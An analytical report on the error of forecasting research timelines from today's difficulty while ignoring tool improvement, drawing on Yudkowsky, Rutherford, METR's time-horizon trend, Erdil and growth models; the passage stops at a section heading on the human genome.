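# Forecasting research at today's difficulty: the error of ignoring better tools

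## What the error is and where the argument comes from

Forecasts of when a technology will arrive often start from a judgement of how hard it would be to build now. In the late 1930s H. C. Dickinson, head of the Heat and Power Division of the US National Bureau of Standards, classed the use of atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically" (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986, *Nuclear Fission*). He based this on the inefficiency of the method physicists then used, which was to split atoms by firing particles at them from accelerators that consumed far more energy than the split atoms released. Uranium fission was discovered soon afterwards, in December 1938. Four years later Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had a chain reaction running in a pile of uranium without an accelerator to drive it.

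Dickinson was right about accelerators. He went wrong in treating them as the only means anyone would have.

In this report, *research tools* are anything that lets a researcher do more, including computers, instruments, software, datasets, established methods and AI assistants. *Research difficulty* is the time and effort a result would take with a stated set of tools, so the same result can have a very different difficulty with the tools of 1942 than with those of 1938. *Remaining work* is the work left before a goal is reached, measured in years at today's rate of progress. Forty years of remaining work take forty calendar years only if that rate stays the same. The *fixed-tools assumption* is the assumption, usually unstated, that future researchers will work with today's tools. A forecaster who makes it turns today's research difficulty directly into a date, which can be too late if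 the tools improve.

### Yudkowsky's argument about tools

The best-known accusation that forecasters make this assumption is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all human intellectual work. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was answering people who proposed to put off work on AI safety until AGI was visibly close. The fourth of his five arguments against waiting is about tools.

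He begins with the reasons that heads of AI laboratories typically give in popular articles for thinking AGI is decades away. First, they don't know how to build it with present technology, or where to start. Second, they find it very hard to get impressive results from current AI. They spend long hours adjusting settings on banks of processors, and they think the public has no idea how much work this takes. Third, they work with AI systems every day and see how stupid these still are. The argument about tools is a reply to the second reason.

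Yudkowsky's argument starts with a question about neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights). How many years back must one go before a single computer-science graduate could now do in a week anything that the whole research community could do then? The most common answer he got on Twitter, from people whose credentials he did not know, was five years. That sounded about right to him from his own acquaintance with the field, though he adds that it is not literally true in every case. A graduate in 2017 had better tools: modern graphics processors, the software library TensorFlow and published recipes for getting networks to train. With these, the graduate could probably do fairly easily what had been possible at all in 2012. He generalises that in machine learning, once people can do a thing at all, they are probably at most a few years from doing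 it easily. The difficulty of the work today is therefore weak evidence about when anything will happen.

Another strand of the reply does not depend on the five-year figure, and it seems the stronger of the two. Laboratories pay their engineers to do what a graduate cannot do in a week. Frontier work is hard for the people who do it in every year, including the last year before AGI. In terms of probability, a forecaster who starts with some odds of "near" against "far" should multiply those odds by

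P(the work feels hard, if AGI is near) / P(the work feels hard, if AGI is far).

If frontier work feels hard either way, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is also close to 1 and the odds barely change. The feeling therefore provides almost no information about the date.

Yudkowsky grants that sceptics would agree in the abstract that tools will improve. But he thinks that when they say AGI is decades off, they are "literally giving an estimate of how long it feels ..." that building it would take with current tools and knowledge. His reason is that he has never read a piece in which they consider this bias and try to correct for it. He names no article in the passage, and the lack of such a discussion in popular articles is weak evidence about how the writers reached their estimates.

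The inventor Ray Kurzweil had made a similar-sounding complaint in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Most long-range forecasters, he wrote, take an "intuitive linear" view, which assumes that progress will continue at its current rate. He explained that a short stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line and that recent experience dominates memory, so even people who have lived through an acceleration expect the present pace to last. His example is a Nobel laureate on a panel who said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off. Kurzweil agreed that a hundred years was a reasonable estimate of the remaining work at the current rate of progress, but he expected it to take 25 calendar years.

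The two complaints differ in what the forecaster gets wrong. Kurzweil's panellist correctly judges how much work remains but misjudges how fast it will get done. Yudkowsky's laboratory head may not have estimated the remaining work at all, and may only feel, after a hard week, that there must be a lot of it. The complaints also require different evidence. Kurzweil has to show that progress as a whole is accelerating, and he estimates that its rate doubles about every decade. His plot of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century shows that computation got cheaper at an increasing pace, which is a much weaker claim. Yudkowsky has to show only that the jobs that are hard today will become easy. That could happen even if the field's overall pace stayed constant, as long as harder jobs kept replacing the ones that had become easy.

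His passage makes two claims. The first is that "this is very hard with our tools" is a poor reason for concluding "this is far off". The second is that people who forecast AGI commonly reason this way. The first claim can be judged on its own, but the second needs evidence of how forecasters reason, because an inference can be bad without being common.

### Making hard things easy and making new things possible

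In the heading of his argument, Yudkowsky claims that future tools will make hard things easy and will let people "do with difficulty things that are impossible now". The five-year figure supports the first claim, because it describes results that somebody had already achieved. It does not cover AGI, which nobody could build in 2017 with any amount of effort. To apply the argument to AGI, Yudkowsky must also assume that better tools will make possible some things nobody can yet do, and that AGI is close enough to be among them.

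There is some support for the first half of that premise. Yudkowsky points out that researchers in 2017 could do, with a great deal of work, things that had been impossible in 2012. The frontier had moved. How much of that was due to tools is harder to say, because his own list of modern tools includes batch normalization, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network, and Adam, a procedure for adjusting its weights. Neither existed in 2012. Each was an idea before it was a tool, and only after publication did it become an established method that any graduate could pick up for nothing. A forecaster can reasonably expect known tools to get cheaper and spread. Expecting a method that nobody has thought of to turn up by a given year is a different sort of bet. (The graduate who repeats the work of 2012 in a week has one more advantage, which is knowing that it can be done.)

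One commenter on the essay, who worked on applications, expected AGI to need "novel theoretical breakthroughs, not just scaling up the algorithms we have today", and said she could not predict how long those would take. She may have been wrong about what AGI requires. But she thought it was distant because an idea was missing, and evidence that routine work gets easier would not address that reason.

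So the reply to the complaint about labour removes a bad reason to expect a late date without giving any reason to expect an early one.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Yudkowsky likens the complaint about labour to a remark by the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the hope of atomic power as "moonshine". On this reading, splitting atoms was slow, hard work, and talk of atomic power may have made physicists feel that people thought their job was easy. Badash and colleagues do think irritation at wild speculation probably prompted the remark, but Rutherford's stated objection was different.

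Rutherford spoke on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. Reports differ on how far he hedged. The *New York Times* version, which Badash and colleagues quote, limits the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". In the London *Times* passage reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he grants that a single reaction might yield much more energy than went into it, and denies only that anyone could gain energy on average. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in *Nature*, omits the conditions and calls such expectations "the merest moonshine". In the version given by his biographer A. S. Eve, Rutherford adds an unconditional forecast that people were not likely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent.

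All the versions rested on a comparison of the energy put in with the energy released. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus, according to the figures Badash and colleagues give in describing a 1936 lecture by Rutherford. At that rate, with protons of one million electronvolts, the machine used 10^14 electronvolts for every 1.7 × 10^7 released. This loss of about six million to one did not depend on how hard the experiment was to carry out.

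Some physicists did expect better apparatus to close the gap. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, was uncertain of ultimate success but called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" and planned to keep raising the share of shots that hit. He was avoiding the fixed-tools assumption, as its critics would recommend. Atomic power still did not come from the proton method, which Backreaction compares to making antimatter at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as fuel for an engine.

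That same September, the physicist Leo Szilard was thinking about Rutherford's remark when he came up with the chain reaction. If a neutron splits a nucleus and the split releases two neutrons, those two can split two more nuclei, and so on, without the experimenter using energy to fire a particle at each one. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls this "the key idea behind atomic bombs". That description fits poorly with using Rutherford as an example of merely underrating tools, because the change came from a new idea.

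The idea was not enough either, because Szilard knew of no element that would behave as required, and beryllium, the first one he suspected, did not work. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the missing fact when they detected barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. The uranium nucleus had split. New tools contributed substantially to this discovery. James Chadwick had identified the neutron only in 1932, and because it has no charge, it can enter a nucleus that would repel a proton. The report in *Nature* that carried the moonshine remark also included a prediction that the neutron would prove a very powerful weapon of research. But Badash and colleagues stress that the chemical separation that revealed the barium was a standard procedure long in use. A forecaster in 1933 who had foreseen every improvement in accelerators for the next ten years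 would still have had no grounds for naming 1942.

In his lecture of January 1936, Rutherford came close to saying what was missing. He said that the neutron opened new possibilities, "if only a method could be found" of producing slow neutrons in quantity for little energy. Niels Bohr is a better example of a scientist judging how far off a goal is by the state of his field. He said in the same month that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more distant usable atomic energy seemed. Rutherford may not even have been sincere in dismissing atomic energy. The historian John Jenkin, whose paper Backreaction summarises, argues that he privately took it seriously and played it down to put off a dreadful weapon. Badash and colleagues report an anecdote that gives this a little support. Around 1930, Rutherford told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that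 nuclear experiments might someday matter to the nation's defence, though they find it hard to tell whether he meant much by it. If Jenkin is right, "moonshine" was never a forecast, and the episode is safer to use as a lesson in logic than as evidence of how experts predict.

A MIRI researcher commenting on Yudkowsky's essay compared working toward a goal that depends on a new idea to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected number of remaining rolls is 20 at the start and still 20 just before the roll that succeeds, so someone who says "twenty more" every time is making no mistake. Better tools let a researcher roll more often, for example by running an experiment in a day instead of a month, and twice as many rolls a year halves the expected wait in years. The fixed-tools assumption is an error about the number of rolls per year, and correcting it does not change the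 odds on each roll. For AGI, nobody knows how many faces the die has or how many times the 1 must come up. Yudkowsky writes, in the passage MIRI quoted when it announced his essay, that it is "hard to guess how many further insights are needed".

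## How to tell what a forecast extrapolates

To check whether a forecaster has made the fixed-tools assumption, a reader can start with what the forecaster extrapolated to reach their date. The name of the method often doesn't show this. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, sort AGI forecasts into expert surveys, crowd forecasts, models built on computing power and extrapolated trends. But a survey records only the date each expert gave, and one expert may have extended a graph while another was thinking about last week's failed experiment.

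It is more useful to separate four things a forecaster can extrapolate. The first is *present difficulty*, where the forecaster concludes that the goal is far away because it looks very hard with today's tools. This is the fixed-tools assumption. The second is a *constant rate*, where the forecaster estimates the remaining work and assumes people will do it at today's pace. This involves the fixed-tools assumption only if better tools will speed up progress. If problems get harder as fast as tools improve, the pace stays the same and the date can be right.

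A *measured trend* is a series of dated results. People achieved each result with the tools they had at the time, so the slope already includes the gains from better tools. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that tools will keep helping at about the same rate, and will miss only a change in that rate. In a *tool model*, the forecaster includes a growing quantity for the tools, such as the factor by which AI assistants speed up research. This avoids assuming that tools stay fixed, but the forecast date depends on the growth figures the forecaster chose.

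These questions sort most texts. Stop at the first yes.

1. Does the calculation include a quantity for tools that changes over time? It is a tool model.
2. Does the author extend a series of dated measurements? It is a measured trend.
3. Does the author estimate how much work is left and assume today's pace? It is a constant rate.
4. Does the argument rest on what today's methods cannot do, or on how hard they are to use? It is present difficulty.

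If the answer to all four questions is no, as with a date given without explanation, the text is not evidence for or against the assumption. The forecast by the Nobel laureate on Kurzweil's panel may be an example, because it was Kurzweil who interpreted the laureate's hundred years as the time the remaining work would take at a constant pace.

In their 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne treated the usual programming method of the time as a permanent limit. They wrote that what computers can do depends on "the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures or rules" (quoted in Erdil, 2025, *What AI can currently do is not the story*). Over the next decade, deep learning produced systems that learned tasks for which nobody had written the rules. Robin Hanson's 2012 estimate extrapolates a constant rate of progress. He asked AI experts how far the field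 had come in twenty years and assumed that pace would continue, which put human-level AI a century or more away.

The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a measured trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The best model at the time could complete about half of the tasks that take a person five hours. That length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The author, who works at the organisation that measures this trend, found that forecasts only a month old already felt "much too conservative", as happens with trend forecasts when the pace increases.

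Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a tool model. She starts from evidence that AI is speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic and works out what follows if the acceleration compounds. The "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That result depends almost entirely on whether the acceleration compounds. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, is also a tool model.

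### METR's time horizon

The five-hour figure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. An AI's *time horizon* is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the AI completes successfully 50% of the time. It does not measure how long the AI works, which is usually several times shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates with new models, explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

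P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, though it can vary widely between individual tasks of that length. GPT-5's horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

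METR plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, which represents exponential growth. In data up to March 2025, this fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. The doubling time depends heavily on the line's start date. The figures below come from METR's original 2025 paper and its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*. The growth per year is calculated from the doubling time.

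| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (2025 paper) | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| 2023 onward (January 2026) | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onward (January 2026) | 89 days | 17-fold |

At the slowest of these rates a tenfold rise takes nearly two years, and at the fastest less than ten months. A forecaster who says only that they "extended the METR trend" has left out the most important choice, which is the rate they used. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also gives an argument for the slower rates. It attributes the recent pace partly to companies putting a growing share of their computing into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once that share is large it can't keep rising so fast, so the post predicts that the pace will drop back in 2026 or 2027.

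The choice of tasks also changes the slope. For models since 2023, the older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days and the newer one gave 131, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. In March 2026, after publishing the January table, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting.

Doublings of the time horizon are not all equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found almost no rise in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Figures in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure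 AI performance*, put the horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) at four minutes and that of o1 (December 2024) at 40, so the leading models covered most of the easy range in that period. This may account for some of the trend's steepness since 2023.

Measurements of long time horizons rest on little data. When METR published the January table, it had 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the other times. Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks that could show its upper limit, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements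 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR has since tried to extend the range in its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the earlier plot's doubling time as four months and reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker where the work called for judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

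So the line may be a good guide to well-specified software tasks and a poor one to research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but from a much lower level than METR's figures would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that projections from benchmarks overshoot this length 33-fold. The ratio is rough because it depends on his adjustments to OpenAI's data and on a rule of thumb for converting a general capability score into a horizon. A gap of that size would still move a forecast date by years if the forecast requires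 AI to do real research and not just pass METR's tests.

### Counting the tools twice

A forecaster who worries about assuming fixed tools can overcorrect. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months and the forecaster wants to know when it will be ten times as long. A tenfold rise takes 3.32 doublings, or 13.3 months. Suppose also that AI assistants made the whole research programme 1.5 times as fast throughout the measurement period. The forecaster divides 13.3 by 1.5 to allow for better tools and gets 8.9 months.

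This counts the factor of 1.5 twice, because the researchers whose work produced the four-month doubling were already using the assistants. Without the assistants, on these assumptions, each doubling would have taken six months and the tenfold rise about 20 months.

What can properly change the date is a difference between the uplift in the past and the uplift in the future, where *uplift* here means the factor by which AI tools speed up the whole research programme:

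months = 13.3 × (uplift during the measurements / uplift during the forecast).

The answer stays at 13.3 months if the uplift stays at 1.5, but falls to about 10 months if the uplift rises to an average of 2.

In practice the mistake is harder to spot, because it doesn't have to involve a division. The 89-day doubling time implies growth about 1.5 times as fast as the 131-day one. A forecaster might choose the 89-day figure, reasoning that AI tools have recently sped up research, then add a further allowance for those same tools.

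You can usually tell what a forecast extrapolates from the dates of its data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that most of the acceleration by October 2026 was due to AI. A forecaster extending the index from data that end in October 2025 therefore has a reason to steepen the line. One who fits only the later data has already included the faster pace, and should add to it only if they expect the speedup from AI to grow further. AI's share of the acceleration is much less certain than the change of slope, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative.

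### Erdil's case for starting from the task

In a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil argues that forecasters rely too much on extrapolation of any sort. He accepts that it is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. But he expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks AI cannot yet do, which have no useful trend to extrapolate. Models score close to zero on these tasks, and a straight line through such scores might put success centuries away.

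Erdil's main recent target is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu took the share of work exposed to language models (about 20% by wages), multiplied it by the share of that work that would be worth automating (23%), and multiplied the result by a cost saving of about 15%. Erdil thinks this figure is reasonable for "LLMs, but better", but says AI systems in ten years will do many things today's can't do at all. He also reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't include programming, mathematics or question answering.

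Erdil starts from the human brain rather than from current AI ability, because the brain proves that a given task is possible with limited resources. He puts its computing power at about 10^15 operations per second, and the total over the first thirty years of life at about 10^24 operations. AI companies can already match both, and on most tasks they have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. They lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations. Erdil assumes that the computation needed to find a suitable algorithm is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between the total people have used so far, perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45. He expects cumulative computing to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which is three factors of ten. Starting from 10^30, that covers three of the remaining fifteen, or 20%. He halves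 this because the model may be wrong, and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true probability is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

Erdil does not assume that tools stay fixed. This kind of difficulty differs from the kind that misled Frey and Osborne because he states it as a number of operations, which does not change when researchers get better software.

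Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is less convincing, because most of his examples do not extrapolate a measured trend. Frey and Osborne took the programming methods of their day as a limit, and Acemoglu treated the range of tasks AI could do as roughly fixed. Their failures are evidence against forecasting from present capability, but little evidence against extrapolating a trend like METR's, which measures how ability changes. Erdil also relies on a trend himself, since he uses the thousandfold growth in computing to turn his estimate of difficulty into a date.

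The weakest step is spreading the probability evenly across factors of ten. Erdil calls this conservative, but he can't learn from the brain how much computing people will need to find the right algorithm. If the ceiling were 10^40 instead of 10^45, the same arithmetic would give 30% before his discount. If the ceiling stayed at 10^45 but the range started at 10^26, it would give 16%. Researchers also don't search the way evolution does. They might find the missing idea with very little computing, or use a great deal and not find it.

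Even so, he has a point about tasks on which AI scores nothing, such as METR's test of designing new evaluations. METR's staff have yet to see a useful design from a model, so there is no trend to extrapolate, and a forecaster who wants a date for that ability has to base it on other evidence.

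## How improving tools change a forecast date

A forecaster with no trend to extend may still have an estimate of the remaining work. If an expert judges that a goal is a hundred years off at today's pace, better tools should shorten that time, and school mathematics is enough to show by how much. The model below only illustrates the arithmetic, using round percentages that do not come from data on any field.

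Let W be the remaining work, in years at today's rate of progress. Three things change that rate over time. Better tools let each researcher do more, by a fraction g each year. Research effort, meaning the people and money behind the work, grows by n. And each further advance takes more work than the last, so difficulty rises by h. Tools and effort multiply the rate and difficulty divides it, so with continuous compounding the rate grows at

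k = g + n − h.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can speed up in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the last, provided that parallel work and shared methods save more time than the extra work adds.

Because W counts years at today's rate, it already allows for the tools people have now. Only later gains belong in g.

Set today's rate at 1, so that after t years it is e^(kt). The progress made by year T is the area under that curve, (e^(kT) − 1)/k. The goal arrives when this area equals W, and solving for T gives

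T = ln(1 + kW) / k.

When k is exactly zero the pace never changes, and T is simply W.

### A hundred years of remaining work

Suppose W is 100, effort and difficulty both grow by 4% a year, and tools do not improve. The growth in effort and difficulty cancels out, so the goal takes 100 years. If tools also improve by 3% a year, it takes 46 years. A forecaster who ignored this improvement would put the date 54 years too late.

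If difficulty rises by 7.5% a year instead of 4%, the net rate k becomes −0.5% and the goal takes 139 years. The forecast of 100 years, which ignores all these changes, is then 39 years too early, and the forecast of 46 years, which corrects only for tools, is 93 years too early. Tools still matter a great deal in this case, because without their 3%, k would be −3.5% and all future research would add up to less than 29 years of progress at today's rate.

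That ceiling exists whenever k is negative, and it equals 1 divided by the size of k. At −1% it is exactly 100 years of progress, so researchers get ever closer to the goal without reaching it. With any faster decline, the ceiling is below the goal.

| Net growth of the rate, k | Years needed if W = 10 | If W = 100 | If W = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | 10.5 | never | never |
| −0.5% | 10.3 | 139 | never |
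| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 8.7 | 46 | 114 |
| 7% | 7.6 | 30 | 61 |

Across the range of k in the table, the date for a goal with ten years of work left varies by about three years, while a goal with a thousand years left could take anywhere from 61 years to forever. The size of the correction depends on k multiplied by W. If that product is positive but below 0.2, a forecaster who assumes a constant pace will overestimate the time remaining by less than 10%.

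The 7% row also shows that errors in W affect the forecast date less when growth is fast. If 100 years of work remain and someone estimates 1,000, the tenfold error only doubles the predicted wait.

Astronomers at the University of Arizona did a related sum in 1999, in a paper that took two days to write, according to its first footnote. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked how long a group with a fixed budget should wait before buying a computer, if the speed it can afford doubles every 18 months. For a job that would take N months on today's machine, the earliest possible finish is after

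26 × (1 + ln(N/26)) months,

where 26 months is the time in which speed grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A job that would run for a century on today's machine can finish in ten and a half years, and one that would run for a thousand years in a little over 15. Any job shorter than 26 months finishes soonest if the group starts at once. Just above that length the gain is still small, and waiting a year before starting a 41-month job saves about three months. *Simulations* (2012) arrives at the same threshold and warns that Moore's law, the doubling that the sum relies on, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

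The astronomers' group buys one machine and keeps it, but researchers can usually adopt new tools during a project. They therefore benefit without waiting, and even short projects gain a little.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) make this kind of correction in *Timelines Forecast*, written for the *AI 2027* scenario. They forecast when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods starts from an AI that scores about as well as the best people on a benchmark of research engineering. They list seven gaps between that system and the superhuman coder, estimate how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress, add up the estimates and then adjust for speed-ups along the way.

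Lifland's median estimates for the seven gaps add up to 42.5 months, or about three and a half years. With k at 7% a year, the formula shortens that by four or five months. His 80% range for the largest single gap runs from 2 to 144 months. Over a period this long, slow improvement in tools hardly matters compared with the uncertainty about how much work is left. But a k of 50% a year would cut the total to about two years.

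### Kurzweil's hundred years in 25

The same formula can be used to check Kurzweil's reply to the Nobel laureate. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, k is ln 2 divided by 10, or 6.9%, and a hundred years of progress takes 30 calendar years rather than the 25 he gave. The rate would have to double about every seven and a half years for the answer to be 25. *Nanotechnology and the Law of Accelerating Returns*, Reason's report on one of his conference speeches, gives his figure as "20 to 25 years". An answer of 20 would require the rate to double about every five years.

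So 25 years is enough only if the doubling speeds up, and Kurzweil claims that it is speeding up. In his plot of calculators and computers, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He argues that better computers help people learn how to build computers, and that this knowledge produces better computers. In his account, this feedback is enough for steady exponential growth, and if spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. His data and argument cover only computing.

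A coarser calculation may also explain the number. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 40 in the first half of the third, for a total of 100 in exactly 25 years. The same method gives about 20,000 years of progress for the twenty-first century, which matches Kurzweil's figure, whereas smooth doubling gives just under 15,000. The match does not prove that he used this method.

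His essay *Reinventing humanity* gives different figures, with 20 years of progress arriving in 14 years and the next 20 in seven. Steady doubling every decade would be slightly faster, at about 12.5 and 6.6 years, so these figures don't require the doubling itself to speed up. But suppose each further block of 20 took half as long as the one before. A hundred years of progress would then arrive in about 27 years, and an infinite amount within 28. A small change in how the doubling behaves can therefore make an enormous difference later, even if it barely affects the first few decades.

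The laureate's forecast depends much more on whether the rate of progress doubles every decade than on the difference between 25 and 30 years. If k were 3%, his hundred years would shrink only to 46.

### When tools speed up only part of the work

Tools rarely help with everything a project involves. Suppose they make a share p of the work s times faster and leave the rest alone. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so the whole runs

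1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If p is 0.6 and s is 10, the project takes 0.46 years and the overall speed-up is 2.2. However large s becomes, the speed-up cannot pass 2.5, because the other 40% of the work takes as long as ever. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives a starker case: if reading the literature and thinking up hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

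The g in a forecast therefore has to describe the whole research programme. Suppose effort and difficulty cancel out, and a tool that handles 60% of the work doubles in speed every two years. A forecaster who uses the tool's own growth rate, about 35% a year, will conclude that a hundred years of remaining work takes about ten years. The right answer is about 43, because the programme never runs more than 2.5 times faster. The programme speeds up at 60% of the tool's rate at the start, but at only 13% of that rate by the time the tool is ten times faster. g holds steady only if tools keep spreading to parts of the work they could not do before.

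The true speed-up can also be lower than the formula's. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still had to review the code, and review became a new bottleneck. The formula assumes that the slow steps take as long as before, but here faster coding made more work for reviewers.

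Lifland and Jurkovic allow for such bottlenecks. They guess that AI agents that raise many researchers' productivity by 50% might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because computing power still limits experiments. They also attribute only about half of AI progress to algorithms. On those figures, a 50% gain in researcher productivity would make overall AI progress about 7.5% faster.

Reallocating the budget has the opposite effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that can shift its spending toward whatever is holding it up. In one example, machines and other non-labour inputs take a third of research spending and then become infinitely productive. Amdahl's law alone would cap the gain at a factor of 1.5. But the laboratory can also spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining work, which multiplies the cap by another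 1.5, to 2.25. If AI can do only half of those non-labour tasks, the cap falls to 1.44.

In the same model, extending machines to new tasks helps far more. If infinitely productive AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, the cap rises to 4, and if it takes over 90% of them, the cap rises to 225. These numbers depend on how badly one slow task holds up the others. Jones bases his value for this on estimates covering hundreds of fields, but those estimates came from differences between the people doing the research, so they may not apply to machines. He also points out that his computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but that economics, his own field, has not sped up by anything close to that factor.

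### What a constant k leaves out

The formula takes g as given, although research results often become research tools. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback by how much the flow of new improvements increases when existing technology gets 1% better. If the flow rises by more than 1%, growth accelerates even without more people or computing power, and if it rises by less, growth slows. The response can also weaken as the technology advances, because skilled labour, computing power or data run short, so acceleration that sustains itself for a few years can later fade.

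Difficulty may not rise at a steady percentage either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models research as getting harder more and more quickly as a field approaches the limit of its current methods. With the paper's illustrative settings and no feedback, a unit of effort yields a quarter of its initial progress halfway to the limit, and a twenty-fifth four-fifths of the way there. A new method can push the limit back. The model also includes a delay, because a better AI system speeds up research only once somebody has built and tested it, and the length of that cycle restricts how fast the gains can compound.

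Extra effort may speed up research less than proportionally. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but a second research team repeating the first team's work adds almost nothing. The earlier example had a 3% gain from tools and a 4% rise in difficulty. If 4% growth in effort (n) adds only 2% to the pace, k drops from 3% to 1%, and the hundred years of remaining work take 69 years instead of 46.

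Finally, someone has to estimate W, and the formula produces a date even if that estimate is a vague "hundred years". With a k of 3%, a W of 100 years gives a forecast of 46 years. If W is actually 1,000 years, that forecast is 68 years too early.

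## How much better tools have lowered research difficulty

A forecaster who wants a figure for g, the yearly gain from tools, usually takes it from a task that people carried out at two dates. If the task cost C₁ in year t₁ and C₂ in year t₂, then each year it became cheaper by a factor of

(C₁ / C₂)^(1 / (t₂ − t₁)).

If the cost of a job fell from $1,000 to $10 in ten years, it fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year. That rate is easy to calculate, but the inputs are hard to get right, because the task has to be the same at both dates, the two costs have to cover the same things, and better tools have to explain the difference. The best-known cases all fail at least one of these conditions, usually in a way that overstates how much the tools helped.

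### The human genome

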